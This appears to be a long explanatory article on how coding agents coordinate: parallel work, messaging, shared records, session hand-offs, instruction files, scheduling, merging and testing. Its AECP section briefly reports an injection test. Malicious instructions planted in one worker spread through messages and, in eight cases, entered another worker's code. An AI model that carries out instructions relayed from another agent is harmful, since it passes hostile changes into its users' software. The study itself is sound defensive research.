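The orchestrator's results matter most for everyday use of subagents. It had both requests but had to delegate each one and write no code itself. With Opus 4.8, it solved two fewer contradictory pairs and three fewer complementary pairs than the single agent, differences small enough to be chance. With the open-weight models, it averaged 13 or 14 percentage points below the single agent and did worse in all six combinations of model and tool. It still did far better than the unaware agents on contradictory pairs. The unaware agents' losses on those pairs seem to come mostly from having no context that holds both requests, and much less from having two agents write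 the code.

Telling an agent that it has a partner made little difference. The rise from 16% to 26% for Opus 4.8 amounts to five pairs and is not statistically significant, and the open-weight average on contradictory pairs did not change. An agent that knows only that someone else is working in the repository can write more cautiously, but it can't guess that the other request will add an option to the same function.

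Messages brought small gains at a higher cost. In the free version, agents could send messages whenever they liked. In the checkpoint version, they had to announce each intended change and reconcile it with their partner before continuing. The table shows results for agents sharing a single message file. Other runs gave each agent its own inbox. Checkpoints with inboxes did best among the ordinary messaging arrangements for Opus 4.8, at 32% and 77%, but cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent on contradictory pairs.

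Dividing each setup's cost by its success rate gives the cost of one working result. On contradictory pairs, a joint success cost as much as 1.6 single-agent runs with the single agent, 7.3 with the unaware agents, and 7.0 with the agents that had inboxes and checkpoints. Messages raised the success rate by about enough to offset their added cost, but parallel work still cost more than four times as much per success as giving both requests to one agent.

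By far the largest improvement came from giving each agent its partner's request word for word, along with a channel and an instruction to solve both problems together. This raised Opus 4.8 to 56% on contradictory pairs. An agent that reads both requests can see the clash before writing any code, instead of having to discover it through conversation. Not all of the success came from teamwork, because in 15% of the conversations one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew. That works for two agents but defeats the purpose of having them. Sharing the requests also requires someone to have collected both, and agents working for separate developers have no one to do this.

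The same pattern holds for all the models, although they differ in skill. On the 85 pairs that every model attempted, the open-weight models averaged 72% on contradictory tasks with one agent, ten points more than Opus 4.8. Their unaware parallel agents scored between 16% and 28%, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8. Being better at the combined job helped little when each agent knew only half of it.

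### Messages that arrive too late

When the Opus 4.8 agents were unaware of each other, 68% of the changes for the original requests and 92% of those for the added ones passed the tests for their own request, yet only 16% of the contradictory pairs worked together. Messages were supposed to prevent two kinds of failure: changes that each pass alone but fail together, which account for 58% of the contradictory failures, and changes that merge cleanly but have mismatched interfaces, which account for 53% of the complementary ones.

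The agents discussed the code or interface that their requests had in common in 88% of contradictory conversations and 76% of complementary ones. They reached a concrete agreement about names, signatures or who would edit what in 59% and 74%, respectively. These conversations were much better than the vague and repetitive exchanges in *CooperBench*, probably in part because the models were newer.

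The agents usually did not read their messages in time. Most sent a message before they began editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and only 21% to 23% reached the other agent before its first edit. After that edit, an agent would have to rewrite working code to act on a message.

*CooperBench* shows that delivering messages faster would not be enough, because its messages went straight into the partner's next prompt and success still did not improve. Some ParallACT runs failed for trivial reasons even when the agents agreed on a correct joint design. Agents created new conflicts by changing variable names or the order of imports. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. In others, both avoided the disputed code, so nobody wrote it.

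Naming one agent to write the disputed code was a better sign that a run would pass. When each agent had its partner's request, 85% of contradictory conversations assigned the shared code to one of them, and conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Ownership may not explain the whole difference, because easier pairs may also be easier to assign. But the way it helps is straightforward, since one agent writes the code that has to satisfy both requests.

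### Letting agents see each other's code

The human pairs and the GPT-5 pairs both worked under tight limits on what they could see. Later tests relaxed those limits for agents. In May 2026, the project behind the benchmark published two sets of results for GPT-5.5. On the full set of tasks, two agents that could fetch each other's code through a shared git server succeeded 51% of the time, while one agent assigned both features succeeded 56% of the time (CooperBench, 2026). The other set covers a subset of 50 tasks and also includes agents with no shared code (CooperBench, 2026).

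| GPT-5.5 arrangement | Full set | 50-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no shared code | not tested | 27% |
| One agent with both features | 56% | 51% |
| Two agents with shared git | 51% | 56% |
| Lead agent and member, with shared task list and notes | 61% | 62% |

Without shared code, a newer model did not close the gap between pairs and single agents. GPT-5.5 pairs scored 27% and a single agent scored 51%, close to GPT-5's 28% and 48% months earlier. When paired agents could access each other's code, their score rose from 27% to 56%. Results on the subset can shift by about seven points in either direction between runs, which is too little to explain that rise.

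The team in the last row also beat the single agent on the full set, by five or six points. One agent, the lead, built its own feature and then combined it with the other agent's work, so one context eventually contained both halves. The team was slower, taking 4 minutes 23 seconds on the typical task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent, because the lead spent about half of its time working alone after its partner had finished.

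The team did worse without the records that both agents could consult. On the subset, successes fell from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48 without the shared task list, and to 15 of 46 without the shared notes. Removing a formal system of requests and replies between the agents did no harm there, and it made almost no difference on the full set (62% without, 61% with).

The team's advantage also depends on the agent software. These results came from OpenAI's Codex. With the same model in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, the team scored 58% in one run and 50% in another, while a single agent scored 56%. Most of the team's failures occurred after git had merged the code without reporting a conflict, for instance because both agents wrote the same helper function in different ways. In a small trial reported in CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), agents working in parallel on 28 pairs of features broke,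 in 7 of the pairs, features that a single agent had got right, while agents working one after the other broke none. Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that working in turn recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs.

Seeing the same files does not guarantee a shared plan. *AgentRoom* (2026) put several agents in a workspace that automatically combines simultaneous edits, so they always have the same text. With only this, "agents converge on bytes but not on intent". Letting agents claim files, announce their progress and look up what the others were doing improved the results. This evidence is weaker than that from the benchmarks, because most of the scores came from a model's judgment of the code and separate tests were used only in a follow-up. It is consistent with the GPT-5.5 results, in which the task list and shared notes were important.

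### Replacing messages with records

AECP (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol), a system by Xue and colleagues from October 2026, removes free-form messages. Agents can communicate only by creating structured records, called artifacts. The software that runs the agents acts on these records, so less depends on an agent remembering to read something or keep a promise.

Before building it, the researchers examined a team of agents that wrote 104 programs while exchanging ordinary messages. They estimated that 27% of the tokens went to exploring things another agent had already explored, and another 22% to rework after agents had made incompatible decisions where their modules met. So boundary problems can waste many tokens even when the team eventually repairs them, and a test of the finished program would not reveal that waste.

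The interface contracts described earlier address the rework. A second kind of record, the *knowledge artifact*, addresses the repeated exploration. It might hold, for example, one worker's discovery that `getUserProfile` returns nothing when the user does not exist.

1. The worker records the finding and the function, file or directory to which it applies. It can attach a short test, which the researchers call a witness.
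2. The software runs the test if there is one, and refuses to publish the finding if the test disproves it.
3. When another worker opens the code for `getUserProfile`, the software adds the finding to what that worker sees.
4. If a worker later doubts the finding, the software runs the test again and withdraws the finding if it no longer holds.

Mediratta and colleagues observed that workers read messages late. The third step addresses this because the second worker does not have to check an inbox or connect an old message with the code it is working on. In one set of runs, at least one finding reached another worker this way in 84% of tasks.

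Xue and colleagues compared a single agent with three teams of three workers, giving all four the same plan for each program. One team could exchange messages freely, and another used AECP's records. In the third, workers could not see or discuss each other's unfinished code, and a manager merged their modules one at a time and tested the result. On average, the team using AECP passed 52% of tests, the team with a manager 48%, the single agent 47%, and the team with messages about 41%.

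The comparison between records and messages is the cleanest because those two teams used the same kind of workspace. It shows that records which the software acts on work better than free messages. With Opus 4.8, the manager's isolated workers scored about 15 percentage points higher on two of the benchmarks than the workers who could message each other. Messaging was evidently no substitute for having someone combine the parts and run them. With GLM-5.2, the workers who could message each other scored higher on one benchmark, so isolation is not always better.

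AECP finished 16.5% faster than the team with messages, but used 46% more tokens than the single agent. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in one worker in 20 cases. With free messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 cases, and in eight of those the harmful change ended up in that worker's code. Under AECP none reached another worker, because there was no message channel. The researchers did not test instructions hidden in the records or in shared code.

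Whether a team was worthwhile depended on the size of the program. In a single set of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent scored highest on the small programs and slightly higher than AECP on the medium ones, while AECP scored highest on the large ones. In a later test, Opus 4.8 chose the number of workers for each of 104 programs based on the dependencies in its plan, and it assigned 39 of them to a single worker. The average time was 19% lower than when always using three workers, and the average score was the same.

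## Passing work from one session to the next

When agents work one after another, the later one inherits the code and tests, the commit history, any notes and instruction files, and sometimes a condensed transcript. It usually doesn't learn which options the earlier agent rejected, why that agent made its choices, or which unwritten rules people followed.

### How a decision loses its reason

Suppose the agent that wrote its own small cache because a popular library corrupted dates was working on a hotel booking program. It had tried the library and seen a booking for 31 March come back as 30 March, because the library stores dates as text and drops the time zone. It had also considered converting the dates before storing them, but dozens of functions would have needed to do the conversion. So it wrote a 60-line cache, tested it with names and prices, and committed it with the message "Add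 cache for bookings".

A week later, the user asks a new session to make cached entries expire after an hour. The agent finds a home-made cache that can't do this, and replaces its 60 lines with three that use a popular library that can. This looks like an improvement, and all the tests pass. But none of the tests stores a date, and the change moves some bookings by a day.

A test that stores a date and reads it back would have caught this if the new session had run it, even if that session had read nothing about the decision. But the test would not record that converting the dates first had been rejected, so a later session might try that next. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a log of decisions to preserve what "neither the code nor the tests can show".

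Some decisions leave no trace in the code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* describes a small repository with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. When an earlier session had recorded the approval, a new session chose the right module in all five runs. Without the record, agents called the choice "a genuine tie" and picked the unapproved module every time. A strong model and a small one gave the same results, since even a more capable model can't infer an unrecorded approval. Random choices would have been right about half the time, so the models probably shared a preference for the unapproved module, and a different setup might have shown a smaller effect.

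### One hand-off between two requests

An agent can still learn a great deal from the code alone. In one arrangement in ParallACT, the benchmark of paired requests, one agent completes its request, and then a second agent starts from the resulting files with a different request, without seeing the first one. Mediratta and colleagues compared this with parallel work, and also tried having the agents alternate, with two turns each. The table shows joint success, with the cost relative to one agent that has both requests. The open-weight columns average six combinations of model and tool.

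| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory (cost) | Opus 4.8, complementary (cost) | Open-weight, contradictory (cost) | Open-weight, complementary (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| One hand-off | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
| Four alternating turns | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% (1.95) | 70% (1.73) |
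| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |

A single hand-off recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs at almost no extra cost. In the Ansible pair, for example, the agent adding dotted names found the stricter rules already in the function and built on them. Opus 4.8 solved that pair in every version where agents took turns. The model's gain on complementary pairs could be chance, with only 35 pairs, but all six open-weight combinations gained significantly on such pairs.

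The extra turns cost much more and brought no clear benefit. The order sometimes mattered. With the open-weight models, contradictory pairs succeeded 60% of the time when the original issue came first and 46% when the added request came first.

Taking turns is slower than working in parallel, and Mediratta and colleagues consider it unworkable for hundreds of developers because each would have to wait for the others. It is more practical for one user's successive sessions, which already run one at a time.

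### When the later agent overwrites the earlier one's work

When hand-offs failed, it was often because the later agent deleted what the earlier one had written. Mediratta and colleagues counted an *overwrite* whenever an agent deleted at least half the lines its predecessor had just added. Overwrites occurred in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% of those on complementary pairs.

Joint success was 26% in runs with an overwrite and 55% in runs without. The earlier agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of the others, while the later agent's pass rate was similar in both. This suggests that overwriting damages the earlier agent's work, and isn't just more common on harder pairs.

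Showing agents the edit history, including who had made each edit, raised overwriting from 15% of hand-offs to 30%, although the researchers had expected it to make agents more careful. In runs with four turns, it also raised the share of runs in which agents restored their own deleted lines from 15% to 39%.

The transcripts suggest an explanation. Agents with the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, took them for a failed attempt at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same lines as existing behavior and extended them. The history also made it easy to restore old versions with a git command.

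This explanation comes from reading transcripts, and no experiment has tested it separately. The measure compares exact text, so it can count a harmless rewrite as an overwrite. The extra overwriting did not clearly reduce success. Opus 4.8 scored 50% on contradictory pairs with the history and 54% without it, and 77% on complementary pairs either way.

A list of edits alone is a poor hand-off document. The history showed what had changed but not the request that explained the changes. Parallel agents did far better once they had each other's requests, so adding the request to the history might also prevent the misunderstanding, but Mediratta and colleagues did not test this.

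### Programs extended over many sessions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over a longer series of hand-offs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages. At each stage, a fresh session receives the existing files and a new specification, but none of the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that hard-codes Python into every function at the start will have to rewrite much of the program later.

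None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages, though newer models have since overtaken it. Each stage repeats the tests from all the previous ones, so an early mistake lowers this score repeatedly. If only the tests for the new stage are counted, GPT-5.5 succeeded 28.1% of the time.

The structure of the code deteriorated too. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity sat in functions that already had many branches, compared with 53% of 473 human repositories. In one run, a main function grew from 38 lines to 240. In 75.5% of runs, a growing share of the lines was duplicated or needlessly wordy. The agents' code also deteriorated about five times as fast per step as human code, but that comparison is less fair because a stage adds a whole feature and a human commit may change only a few lines.

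Agents told to avoid bad habits wrote cleaner code at first, but the code generally still deteriorated, and they passed slightly fewer stages.

These results don't show whether messy code makes the next session fail. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents three successive tasks from the history of a real Python repository. The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 comparisons, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. If the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

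Nearly all the disadvantage came from inherited faults. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests for an earlier task. In one example, an agent split a file into lines incorrectly, and the next session reused the faulty code. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well with it as with the developers' code (56.6% and 54.3%).

So correct agent-written code seems to be a sound starting point, at least for a while. But the repositories were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three small changes may be too few for poor structure to matter. Agents repaired almost none of the faults they inherited, but the tests that revealed those faults were hidden, so no session had a failing test to investigate.

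### Separating lost context from bad code

Neither benchmark shows how much harm comes from forgetting. Orlanski and colleagues removed the conversation while also letting the code deteriorate, so its effect can't be separated from that of the code. Pan and colleagues started every task in a fresh session, so their comparison measures only the effect of the code. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because problems in the code still accumulate in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), where agents carry their context from task to task and condense it when necessary.

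KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, kept the code the same and varied what the new session knew about it. They stopped an agent at 181 points during 75 bug-fixing tasks, for instance just after its first test result, and gave the half-changed repository to a fresh agent. Some fresh agents received only the repository, while others also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary or a structured note with fixed headings. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, counting both the agent's actions and the tools' responses. The original agent always ran on Qwen.

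| What the new agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% (99 steps) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Full log | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Structured note | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

Lost context mainly led to extra work. Notes reduced the number of steps by 20% to 46%, but improved the success rate significantly only for Devstral. The structured note did no better than the summary. The full log did best, but it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as either kind of note did, and would not be practical for long projects.

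The experiment tested small models on single bugs, so it provides little evidence about forgetting the design of a large program. A full answer would require testing both kinds of code, each with and without the earlier conversation, over many sessions.

A transcript can also do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through bug-fixing tasks. The second model always received the edited files, along with the full transcript, a summary or nothing else. They paired Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

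| Hand-off | Full transcript | Summary | No transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 69.2% | 69.6–71.8% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 65.6% | 63.7–66.8% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 79.8–80.4% | 75.4% |

The stronger models did better without seeing the weaker models' reasoning, but the weaker models benefited from seeing the stronger models' reasoning, and summaries preserved most of that benefit. With the Claude models, it was better still to discard Haiku's attempt and let Opus start again. That solved 79.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.90, including the discarded attempt, whereas continuing from the full transcript cost $1.61. How much of a transcript to pass on therefore depends on how good its reasoning is.

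### Instruction files

Every new session automatically receives the project's instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four combinations of agent and model. Files written by the agents themselves slightly lowered success on both sets of tasks, though the differences could easily be due to chance, and raised costs by at least 20%. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance, but they did significantly better than the agents' files.

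The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. General overviews of the repository didn't help, probably because an agent can explore the files for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that the repository doesn't already explain, such as unusual conventions. Their tests mostly checked whether the code worked, so they could have missed the benefit of stating such requirements. For example, an agent that picks the unapproved login module may still pass every test.

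Instruction files also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and compared agents' runs with each line left alone, corrected or deleted. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but agents often piped its output through another program, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing.

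The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so the problem would not have shown up in a benchmark that counted only successes. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. No agent repaired the file, so later sessions would make the same extra calls. Deleting the line didn't reduce Sonnet's calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

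A wrong file path eventually produces an error, but an outdated decision may not. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which instruction files prescribed different conventions from those in the code. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. If the caching library is fixed next year, an instruction never to use it will keep affecting the program unless the instruction includes the reason.

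### Memory and decision records

Some coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, also keep a persistent memory, a store of notes that the agent writes for later sessions. But an agent may not read them. In an experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had four relevant notes, working tools for reading them and instructions to do so, but never opened the store in 114 turns. When the software put the notes directly into the context, agents did use them. The experiment had only a few runs, and all the graded ones passed their tests, so it can't establish whether the notes improved the code.

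*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory under favorable conditions, using 111 tasks on which some earlier experience had already helped one model. Giving that experience directly to five other models raised the success rate of four of them by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, though every gain could have been due to chance. The paper also tested four existing memory systems, which had to find useful experience in the project's history themselves, with three models each. In 11 of the 12 combinations, they did no better than no memory.

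*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested a simpler reminder, which told a small model its last finding after older text had dropped out of its context. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. Over the first 48 tasks, it had solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without, so small trials of memory can mislead.

These disappointing results don't contradict the complete success of the note about the login module. Most bug-fixing tasks can be solved from the repository, so a memory offers only a hint. The note helped more because the repository didn't record which login module had been approved.

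A *decision record* can keep such facts, and usually states the situation, the decision, the alternatives and the consequences. *Lore* (2026) argues that these records cover large choices, such as which database to use, but miss the far more numerous small ones, and that they go stale because someone has to maintain them separately. It proposes putting the reasons in commit messages, which stay attached to the changes they explain. A later session would still have to look up the commit to find the reason for the cache.

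### What to put in a hand-off note

For the booking program, a useful note might look like this.

```
DONE       Booking entries in cache.py expire after an hour.
NEXT       Search results don't expire yet.
CHECKED    pytest tests/test_cache.py: 13 pass, 1 fails (test_evict).
           It also failed before this session.
DECIDED    Keep our own cache. The library turned 31 March into 30 March.
REJECTED   Converting dates before storing them. Dozens of functions
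           would have to remember to do it.
REOPEN IF  The library can store a date with its time zone.
UNSURE     Two servers sharing one cache: not tried.
UNDO       Delete scratch.py, left over from an experiment.
```

The entries on progress, checks, doubts and things to undo resemble the structured notes that KC and Budathoki tested. Those notes clearly saved effort, but a plain summary worked about as well. KC and Budathoki tested the notes as a whole, so their results don't show which entries mattered. They told the new agents to treat the notes as evidence to check, because a note can omit something important or pass on a mistaken interpretation.

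The runs with Sonnet 5.5 provide separate evidence for including a correct test command. The evidence for listing failing tests is indirect. Pan and colleagues found that inherited faults did most of the damage in their experiments, but they didn't test whether a warning would have led the next session to fix them.

The login experiment, which was small and artificial, supports recording the decision itself. Only advice supports recording the reasons and rejected options as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the alternatives, constraints and evidence behind a choice so that someone can reconsider it later. It also warns that asking a model to explain an old decision is different from re-examining it with the original information, so the agent should write down the reason when it makes the choice. No controlled test has compared notes with and without rejected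 options, although recording them would have saved the cache.

The note should go into the next session's opening prompt, since an agent may never open a file it has to look for. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests testing the note by starting a new session with only the note from the old conversation and asking what is finished, what remains open and what to check next. If the user has to fill in an answer, the note is incomplete.

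## Scheduling, merging and testing the combined program

Agents that work one at a time make fewer conflicting changes than agents that work in parallel, but they take longer. Running tasks in parallel only when they touch different files can keep much of both benefits.

### Which tasks can run together

Before any agent starts, a scheduler needs each task's *scope*, meaning the files the agent may change, and a list of the interfaces the task relies on. Tasks with overlapping scopes run at different times, unless someone can narrow one of the scopes so they no longer overlap. When one task changes an interface that another relies on, the changed interface merges first.

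Suppose four tasks are waiting for the hotel booking program.

| Task | Files it may change | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cents: store each price in cents, as `price_cents` | `booking.py` | nothing new |
| Revenue: add monthly revenue to the report | `report.py` | prices from `booking.py` |
| PDF: let users save the report as a PDF | `report.py`, `pdf.py` | nothing new |
| Help: rewrite the help page | `help.html` | nothing new |

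Revenue and PDF both edit `report.py`, so they can't run together, and Cents has to merge before Revenue. A good schedule is to run Cents, PDF and Help at the same time, merge them, and then start Revenue. If each task takes 20 minutes, the job takes about 40 minutes instead of 80, and Revenue's agent can read the new price field in the merged code.

Revenue could also start in the first round if its brief gives the new field's name and unit and its code merges after Cents. That would save no time here, because PDF would then have to wait for Revenue. Starting early could save a lot of time in a long chain of dependent tasks, but each agent would be writing code for an interface it couldn't yet run.

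The schedule works only if the scopes list every affected file. If the confirmation email also prints the price and nobody lists that file, Cents will break the email even though every agent follows the plan. The co-change history may show that the email and pricing files usually change together.

### NP-Bench

*NP-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests this kind of schedule. It comes from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, the paper with the two login modules, whose sole author also built Nerveplane, the coordination software under test. Nerveplane's planner works as follows:

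1. It links each task that changes an interface to every task that uses the interface.
2. It makes the first task that lists a file the file's owner. It then flags any later task that lists the same file, and any task that relies on a changed interface, because these need new instructions.
3. It sets the merge order by repeatedly picking a task that isn't waiting for another one. If tasks depend on each other in a circle, it drops a link.
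4. It goes through the tasks in that order and puts each in the earliest batch where no other task has an overlapping scope.

The last step is based only on files, so a task can end up in the same batch as the one that changes its interface. The first task's agent then has to work from a description of the change.

The benchmark compares the planner against two alternatives, no coordination and warnings that tell an agent when a teammate's edit affects a file relevant to its work. The first comparison used nine scripted scenarios. An integration counted as clean if the changes merged without a conflict and the result passed a test.

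| | No coordination | Warnings | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean integrations | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |

Without coordination, only the control scenario, which had unrelated tasks, succeeded. Warnings worked when one task followed another, but came too late when agents edited at the same time. These results show that the planner's logic is sound, but not that real agents will follow its plan, because the simulated agents always did.

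The live trials tested real agents in a small number of runs. The main trial used the invoice scenario described earlier, where one agent changes and renames a field that another agent's code reads. With the planner, the merged program worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all 5 with GPT-5-Codex and 3 of 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With warnings instead of the planner, or with no coordination, it never worked. In five runs of another trial, no agent edited a file that the plan had put off limits.

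The comparison with warnings was uneven, because the planner gave the second agent the exact new field, while the warning mentioned only that a teammate might be editing something. A detailed warning might have worked as well, even if it came late, but the paper leaves that test to future work. The author also supplied every scope by hand, so NP-Bench shows that agents can follow a good schedule, but not whether software can work out the scopes from ordinary requests.

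### Why repairing the merge recovers little

Agents working for developers who don't know about each other have no common schedule, so their changes are first combined at the merge. To test how much the merge itself could repair, Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining the work of Opus 4.8 agents that were unaware of each other.

| Merge rule | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
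|---|---|---|
| Join the two sets of edits | 10% | 51% |
| Use git merge, with any conflict counting as failure | 14% | 54% |
| Have a model resolve the conflicts | 16% | 54% |

On the 50 contradictory pairs, these rates amount to five, seven and eight successes, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The model helped the open-weight agents more clearly, raising their average on contradictory pairs from 9% with git merge to 19%. A single hand-off between the same agents reached 60%.

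The two mechanical rules score low partly because the researchers selected contradictory pairs whose correct solutions don't merge mechanically. The model's score is more informative because a model can rewrite code. But the model starts from two finished answers to different requests, and the right answer may be in neither. In the sorting example, keeping either agent's line drops one developer's request, and writing a line that satisfies both requires knowing that both requests matter.

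The merging agent in *The Specification Gap* also did well only when it had the full specification. A stronger model given both requests would probably repair more of these pairs than the resolver did, but it would be redoing much of the work as a single agent.

Late repair seems better suited to agents that already agree on the design. When the Opus agents had inboxes and had to synchronize at checkpoints, success on contradictory pairs was 32% with the resolver and 22% with git merge, though this difference too could be chance. A resolver doesn't need the reason for a change to fix a clash over variable names or import order.

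### Tests that cross the boundary

A merge without conflicts shows only that git could combine the text, so someone still has to run the result. A *unit test* checks one part of a program, often with a stand-in for whatever that part connects to. If one agent writes the code, the test and the stand-in, all three contain the same guess about the connected part. For example, if Revenue's agent never learned about the change to cents, all three would still use the old unit.

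```python
# unit test: passes
def test_revenue():
    bookings = [{"price": 80}, {"price": 120}]     # stand-in
    assert revenue(bookings) == 200

# integration test: fails
def test_revenue_with_real_bookings():
    save_booking(price_cents=8000)
    save_booking(price_cents=12000)
    assert revenue(load_bookings()) == 20000
```

An *integration test* runs the real parts together. This one stops with an error because `revenue` reads a "price" field that the real bookings no longer have. Adding more unit tests with the same stand-in would not have revealed the problem.

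A *contract test* checks each side separately against the same written agreement, such as a sample booking with `price_cents` set to 8000. The booking code has to produce records in that form, and the report code has to accept them. Neither agent needs the other's code, so both can run the test before merging. But the test covers only what is in the agreement. If the sample doesn't specify whether the price includes tax, both sides can pass even if one includes tax and the other doesn't.

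An *end-to-end test* uses the program as a customer would, for instance by booking a room for $80 and checking that the report shows $80. It can expose a bad connection that nobody thought to list, such as the price in the confirmation email. But it is slower, and a failure may appear far from its cause. Merging one change at a time and testing after each merge makes the cause easier to find. Whoever writes the expected results should have the requests for both sides, or the test may be based on one side's misunderstanding.

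Some faults appear only when two parts are combined, so checking the parts one by one will never find them. Carlini describes an example in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler that had to build the Linux kernel. Carlini's test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the files compiled with the new compiler, and switching some of those back to GCC narrowed the search. Even after every file worked this way, some pairs of files still failed together.

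The agents found such pairs by *delta debugging*, which repeatedly shrinks a failing set. Suppose the kernel fails only when files 2 and 7 out of eight both go through the new compiler. It works when only files 1 to 4 go through that compiler, and also when only files 5 to 8 do, so the failure must involve at least one file from each half. The search keeps compiling files 5 to 8 with the new compiler and tries smaller subsets of files 1 to 4 until only file 2 is left. It then does the same for the other half and finds file 7.

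### Large programs built by many agents

Carlini's compiler, from February 2026, is one of several large programs whose makers have described how agents built them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) and the later *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describe a web browser that agents wrote at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor's agents then rebuilt the database SQLite, which *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) covers the software that runs GitHub's coding agent. All these accounts come from companies that sell AI agents or models, including Sumner's, since Anthropic owns Bun.

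| Program | Size | Agents and time | Source of the required behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions, two weeks | Compiler test suites and GCC |
| Cursor's browser | over 1 million lines | Hundreds of agents at once, about a week | Web specifications and written instructions |
| Cursor's SQLite | 9,908 lines of engine code in one run | A group of planners and workers, scored after four hours | SQLite's 835-page manual |
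| Bun | about 780,000 lines | Up to 64 agents at once, 11 days | The original program and its test suite |
| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 lines | 128 pull requests, about 14.5 weeks | The original program and automated tests |

In four of the five projects, the agents were writing a program to match or replace a finished one, which settled many questions that separate agents might have answered differently. Even the SQLite agents, which had no access to SQLite's code, its tests or the internet, worked from a manual that described a mature product.

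Bun's agents had the most complete specification, because the old code settled the internal interfaces as well. Sumner had them translate each of 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file, so a function and its callers in other files already had a working pattern to follow. Rust has memory rules that Zig doesn't, so the old code couldn't settle everything. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. The results went into two shared files. A trial on three source files came before the full translation.

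The agents then wrote the entire translation before any of it ran. Merging so late would be reckless for a new design, and even here it left about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents divided by component. When the full tests first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions, and it made over a million checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after confirming that the tests were actually running.

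GitHub replaced its software piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the old and new code ran together, people reviewed the changes, and releases continued throughout. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft also replaced a program while it was in use. Sumner rejected gradual replacement for Bun because it needs temporary code to connect the two languages. But it gives developers a working program to test after every merge, so new faults are easier to trace. GitHub's merges were still large, averaging more than 6,000 lines of the finished program per pull request.

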